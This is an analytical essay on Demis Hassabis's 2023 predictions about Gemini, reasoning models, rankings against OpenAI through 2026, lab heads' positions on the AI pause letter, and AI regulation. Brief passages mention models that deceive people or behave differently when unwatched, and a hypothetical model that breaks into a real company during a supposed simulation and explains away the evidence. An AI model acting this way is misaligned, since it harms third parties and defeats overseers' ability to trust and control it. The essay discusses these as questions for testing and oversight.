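In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which came much closer to what Hassabis had described to Knight. AlphaProof uses a language model to propose steps in a mathematical proof and a search procedure to explore them. The steps are written in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every line and confirm with certainty that a proof is correct. AlphaProof can then learn from its own successful proofs, much as AlphaGo learned from games it had won. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and a companion program for geometry solved a fourth, though the hardest took days of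 computing. Gemini had only a supporting role, translating ordinary mathematical problems into Lean to provide training material.

Soon afterwards, OpenAI became the first to bring reinforcement learning on checkable problems to general-purpose chatbots, with its reasoning models of September 2024. Google followed that December with an experimental reasoning version of Gemini. By July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini's Deep Think mode, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers, could solve five of the six Olympiad problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model of its own.

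Hassabis was right in June 2023 that methods of this kind would greatly improve language models. He was early by more than a year, and wrong if he thought DeepMind's experience with games would give Google the first such product. Reasoning models resemble AlphaGo only loosely. Both learn from trial and reward, but reasoning models can do so without AlphaGo's value network or its tree of moves. Hassabis's phrase "some of the strengths" is vague enough to cover this loose resemblance.

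### Gemini and ChatGPT since then

Gemini has long surpassed the ChatGPT of June 2023, but so have many other models. Comparing Gemini with OpenAI's current models is more interesting. Google took the lead for a while in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro debuted in first place on LMArena that March, 21 months after the interview. In January, Hassabis had told Albergotti in *Demis Hassabis on what's next after his Nobel Prize* that Gemini was "by far, the best multimodal model".

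By the summer of 2026, Google had fallen behind. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late while OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing powerful new models. On 5 August Hassabis, who had led Google DeepMind throughout his interviews with Knight, stepped down as its chief executive. He became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs it as senior vice president and oversees Gemini.

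*The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contains Pichai's and Hassabis's messages to staff, presents the change as a way to free Hassabis for larger questions about AGI, which he wrote was "close at hand". *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) gives more weight to the delays and to the loss of senior people, including a Gemini co-lead who went to OpenAI. These explanations are compatible. Hassabis also wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while", so he may have been less involved in their day-to-day development than his old title suggested.

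Gemini 4 arrived eight weeks later, and since then the ranking has changed almost monthly. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one index:

- On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put the first Gemini 4 model level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 53 points. Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash line had scored 30.
- On 28 October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google in first place with 59 points, on a revised version of the index.
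- On 18 November, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave the newest model 61 points and third place, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

As with Ultra's results in 2023, only selected users had access to Carbon when it took first place. By the time Google opened Carbon to everyone on 10 November, it had at most a week left at the top. Neon was available on the day of its launch, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that it replaced Argon in the Gemini app.

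A single index also hides large differences. In the October tests, Carbon led on four of nine evaluations but not in coding or office work. When Carbon failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 11% of the time and otherwise declined to answer, while GPT-6 Astra gave a wrong answer 50% of the time. Someone who needs a model to decline rather than guess might reasonably have preferred Gemini even when OpenAI ranked higher overall.

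OpenAI still has the larger audience. The Gemini app had over 950 million monthly users in August 2026, according to Pichai and Hassabis, and Alphabet said in October that the number had passed 1 billion. OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Its monthly total must be at least that high and is probably higher, because a weekly count leaves out people who didn't use its products that week. Comparing a weekly figure with a monthly one therefore understates OpenAI's lead. The difference in what the figures cover is harder to correct for. OpenAI's figure is for the whole company, while Alphabet's covers only the Gemini app and leaves out people who read Gemini's answers in Google Search.

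## What the lab heads said about safety, and how Knight weighed it

At the MIT event in April 2023 where he talked about giant models, Altman also answered a question from Lex Fridman, a podcast host and AI researcher, about an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, had published the letter in March. More than 1,000 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They wanted labs to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. During those months, labs and independent experts would "jointly develop and implement a set of shared safety protocols", as quoted in Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson*.

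### Altman on the pause letter

Altman complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He said an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, calling the letter "sort of silly" in that sense. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*, he also objected that the signatories had left out safety issues raised by the "other things on top of GPT-4" that OpenAI was doing.

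The complaint about nuance is partly fair. "More powerful than GPT-4" could refer to parameters, training compute or test scores, and a lab can raise one of these while another falls. The mistake about GPT-5 was embarrassing for the signatories, but their case for a pause didn't depend on it. If anything, the complaint about GPT-4 weakens Altman's position, because any problems the signatories had missed in the existing model would have been a reason to ask for a broader pause.

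Altman said he "totally" agreed with the signatories about the need for caution and more rigor, and that the safety bar has to rise as models become more capable. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) reports that he also mentioned OpenAI's six-month wait between training GPT-4 and releasing it. The signatories had asked for a delay of the same length but a different kind. OpenAI's wait gave it time to study a finished model but didn't stop it from working on the next one.

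He also argued for releasing models early. Gizmodo quotes him defending "putting these systems out into the world", even though they were deeply imperfect, so that people could experience them and understand their benefits and drawbacks. This is a reasonable way to learn about harms that show up quickly and that a company can repair, such as false answers, but a poor way to learn about harms that are rare or irreversible.

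OpenAI was not pausing in the meantime. In late March it had announced plugins, which let GPT-4 browse the web, run code and take actions on a user's behalf. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) describes these as probably the "other things" Altman had in mind. A model that can act on websites can do harm it could not do by only writing text, so a lab can increase the risk without training a larger model.

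In May, Altman again told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 within six months. In June he told an audience in India that "we are nowhere close to it", mentioning safety audits among the work still to do. If OpenAI kept to this, it put off training GPT-5 for longer than the six months the letter asked for, even though it hadn't signed. But it did so alone, for its own reasons, and without the shared protocols the pause was meant to produce.

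GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about 28 months after the MIT event. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4o, its first reasoning models and GPT-4.5. Altman's "some time" was accurate for the product name, but an audience that took it as a promise of slower progress would have been wrong.

At the end of May 2023 Altman signed a much shorter text from the Center for AI Safety, saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement hardly had more nuance than the letter he had criticized. But his positions were consistent, because following the first letter would have set OpenAI's work back six months, while the second contained no specific demands. His signature is evidence that he took the danger seriously, or wanted people to think so, but it doesn't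 show what he would give up to reduce it.

### What Hassabis told Knight in June 2023

Hassabis had also signed the extinction statement, a few weeks before Knight interviewed him about the upcoming Gemini. According to VentureBeat's *More details emerge about Google DeepMind efforts to surpass ChatGPT*, he said that nobody can be certain AI will turn out to be very dangerous, but that at the present rate of progress people have little time left to work out safeguards. He added that he could see what his team was building into Gemini and had "no reason to believe" it wouldn't work. In context, this was more likely his reason for expecting progress to stay fast than a reassurance about safety.

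He was much more confident about the benefits. In a passage that Harrison Dupré quotes, he said that "if done correctly" AI would be the most beneficial technology ever for humanity, and that "we've got to boldly and bravely go after those things". ForkLog's *DeepMind CEO says Gemini outperforms ChatGPT* (2023) gives health and climate research as his examples, and reports that he saw working out the risks of more powerful models as the main challenge. This is partly a measurement problem, because a lab can't decide whether a model is safe to release without reliable tests of what it can do and whether people can control it.

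Hassabis argues that the benefits of AI are enormous, that the risks are real but nobody knows how large, and that people should therefore continue with care. In Wired's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis Says Its Next Algorithm Will Eclipse ChatGPT*, Knight paraphrases him more strongly, as saying it is imperative that humanity not stop developing AI.

### From caution to speed

Even if humanity must not stop developing AI, that isn't a reason to hurry. A delay would preserve most of the benefits Hassabis described. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years, and a catastrophe would destroy all of them. Waiting a year would lose one fiftieth of the total, including the lives a new drug would have saved that year. The delay would still be worth it if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. Someone who says that nobody knows how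 large the risk is can't easily dismiss a reduction of that size. Having too little time to develop safeguards is also a reason to delay.

It is harder to say whether a delay would reduce the risk at all, and Hassabis disagreed on this point with the people who wanted a pause. He had refused to sign their letter, and he argued that a pause would stop only those who signed it, that China would have to join, and that nobody could monitor it. He added that chips would keep improving during a pause, so after a long moratorium many more people would have the computing power to build dangerous systems. The objections about membership and monitoring are strong. The one about chips is weaker against the letter, because his example was a ten-year moratorium and hardware changes much less in the six months the letter proposed.

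If others will build the technology anyway, a careful lab may think the world is safer with that lab in front. Hassabis's caution needs this step to justify a faster Gemini, and the step holds only if the lab is more careful than its rivals and remains so under pressure. The argument also depends on how much the lab speeds up everyone else. VentureBeat notes that Google had merged its two AI divisions that April to meet the threat from OpenAI, and a strong Gemini would give OpenAI a reason to move faster in turn. Each lab can have a sensible reason to speed up, even if the result leaves everybody worse off. Hassabis told Axios (2025) at a summit in Paris that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep the technology safe.

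His argument depends heavily on the phrase "if done correctly", and he didn't say who would judge whether that condition had been met. He used nearly the same phrase two years later in Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, which noted that an old pledge against military use was gone and that Google now sold services including DeepMind's AI to armed forces. A company that can revise its own conditions can always claim to have met them, even though there are defensible reasons for selling AI to democratic governments.

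### Hassabis's warnings before and after

Hassabis had sounded different in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said in Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023), rejecting Facebook's old motto of releasing a product first and fixing it later. He compared some competitors to experimenters who don't realize they are holding dangerous material. His comments came close to objecting directly to the approach Altman defended at MIT three months later.

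Nothing Hassabis told Knight in June contradicts the Time interview, since a person can believe in both caution and boldness. But his emphasis had changed, along with his job. In January he ran a research lab with no popular chatbot, and by June he was responsible for Google's competitor to ChatGPT.

By 2026 Hassabis was warning more loudly again. In May he called the coming year of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, "a practice run" for AGI, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He considered Mythos, an Anthropic model that had taken businesses and governments by surprise, a "good warning shot". He admitted to choosing "a little bit provocative" words to create urgency, which is a reason for some caution when reading his other forecasts.

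In July he published a plan. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight:

- Labs would at first share their most advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, so that the body could test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities.
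- Once the tests had proved themselves, passing them would become a condition of release in the US market.
- The rules would cover every model at the frontier, from any country, including models that anyone can download.
- If the dangers grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports Hassabis's complaint that we are not giving ourselves "the time and space" to get AI right, which is close to the view of those who signed the 2023 letter. His plan also deals with some of his objections to that letter, because it provides a monitor and would eventually bind labs that had not volunteered. It could stop a foreign lab from selling a model in America, but not from training one. He also wanted a slowdown only if dangers mounted, so the tests would have to detect a danger early enough for the labs to act. That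 makes the measurement problem he had raised with Knight three years earlier even more important.

### Knight's position in October 2023

Knight cared more about who was setting the agenda than about a pause. He told Holland Michel in the Carnegie Council interview that the past year had turned AI ethics "upside down". Researchers who worried about bias and misinformation were losing ground to people who talked to governments about superintelligence. The British government was about to hold an international summit focused on existential risk, and he feared it would neglect problems "you could actually hold companies to account on".

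His main example was persuasion. He argued that a company could use the training on human judgments that had helped make ChatGPT popular to make a model convincing about a product or a political position. The model might then shift people's views gradually over many conversations without their noticing. He did not dismiss the larger dangers, which he said nobody could disprove, but he thought people naturally paid most attention to the most frightening possibility.

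Extinction and bias compete for attention at a two-day summit, where ministers have only so many hours. They compete less in research and law, because many of the same measures help with both kinds of risk. Outside access to models, for example, lets one researcher look for political bias and another look for signs that a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that no one is watching. Deception poses both kinds of risk, since a chatbot that misleads a customer does harm now, and the same tendency would be far more dangerous in a system that people trusted to report on its own work.

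Knight came close to this view. He found much of the talk about existential risk "performative" and wanted to get into the details. He mentioned papers on models that try to deceive people, and asked whether this was really a problem and whether developers could easily fix it. He also wondered whether it was wise to copy human intelligence so closely, given how much trouble very intelligent humans cause.

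His complaint about secrecy applied to both kinds of risk. He objected to companies refusing to reveal how their models worked while proposing a national register and a permission system for powerful AI that would in practice admit only themselves. Altman had given him grounds for this at MIT, when he was asked whether OpenAI would stay transparent and answered that "we certainly plan to continue doing that". Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, training compute, data and training method. The company cited both competition and safety, so outsiders could not tell which reason applied to which detail.

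Much of the regulation felt to Knight "like theater". He expected the US government to collect voluntary promises and otherwise leave the companies alone, because it saw AI as a source of economic and military advantage. He thought the European Union's proposals were only slightly more stringent.

### Knight's expectations and the events of 2026

Knight's interest in specific misbehavior has held up best. By 2026 Hassabis was proposing that frontier models be tested for deceptive abilities before release, the sort of close study Knight had asked for. The proposal shows that a lab head took the problem seriously, though not that anyone had a reliable test for it.

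Knight had asked whether developers can easily fix misbehavior, which depends on where the fault lies. Suppose a lab tells a model that a security test is a simulation, but a wrong network setting gives the model internet access, and it breaks into a real company. Engineers can correct the setting in an afternoon. If the model also explained away signs that the company was real, part of the fault is in the model, which is harder to fix. While discussing military uses, Knight had warned that developers can't just put such systems "out there and see what happens", because the systems don't always behave predictably.

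Knight did worse on regulation. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Axios reports that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, and that OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Knight was right that officials would see AI as a strategic asset, but he expected this to make them leave it alone, when it may also make them want to control who gets it.

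The order was far from the meaningful regulation he had in mind, however. Officials had no established rules or procedure, so Anthropic could not have known in advance what standard to meet, and outsiders could not check whether it had met one. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" and proposed his watchdog as the remedy. His plan partly addresses Knight's complaint about registers that serve the companies proposing them, since independent members would hold most of the board seats. But the industry would fund the watchdog, and Hassabis told Axios that being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset" for a lab.

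Knight was more accurate about voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, had made safety commitments to the White House that no law required them to keep. Three years later, Hassabis's plan would still begin with labs choosing to share their models. OpenAI's restriction on GPT-5.6 was only nominally voluntary, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.
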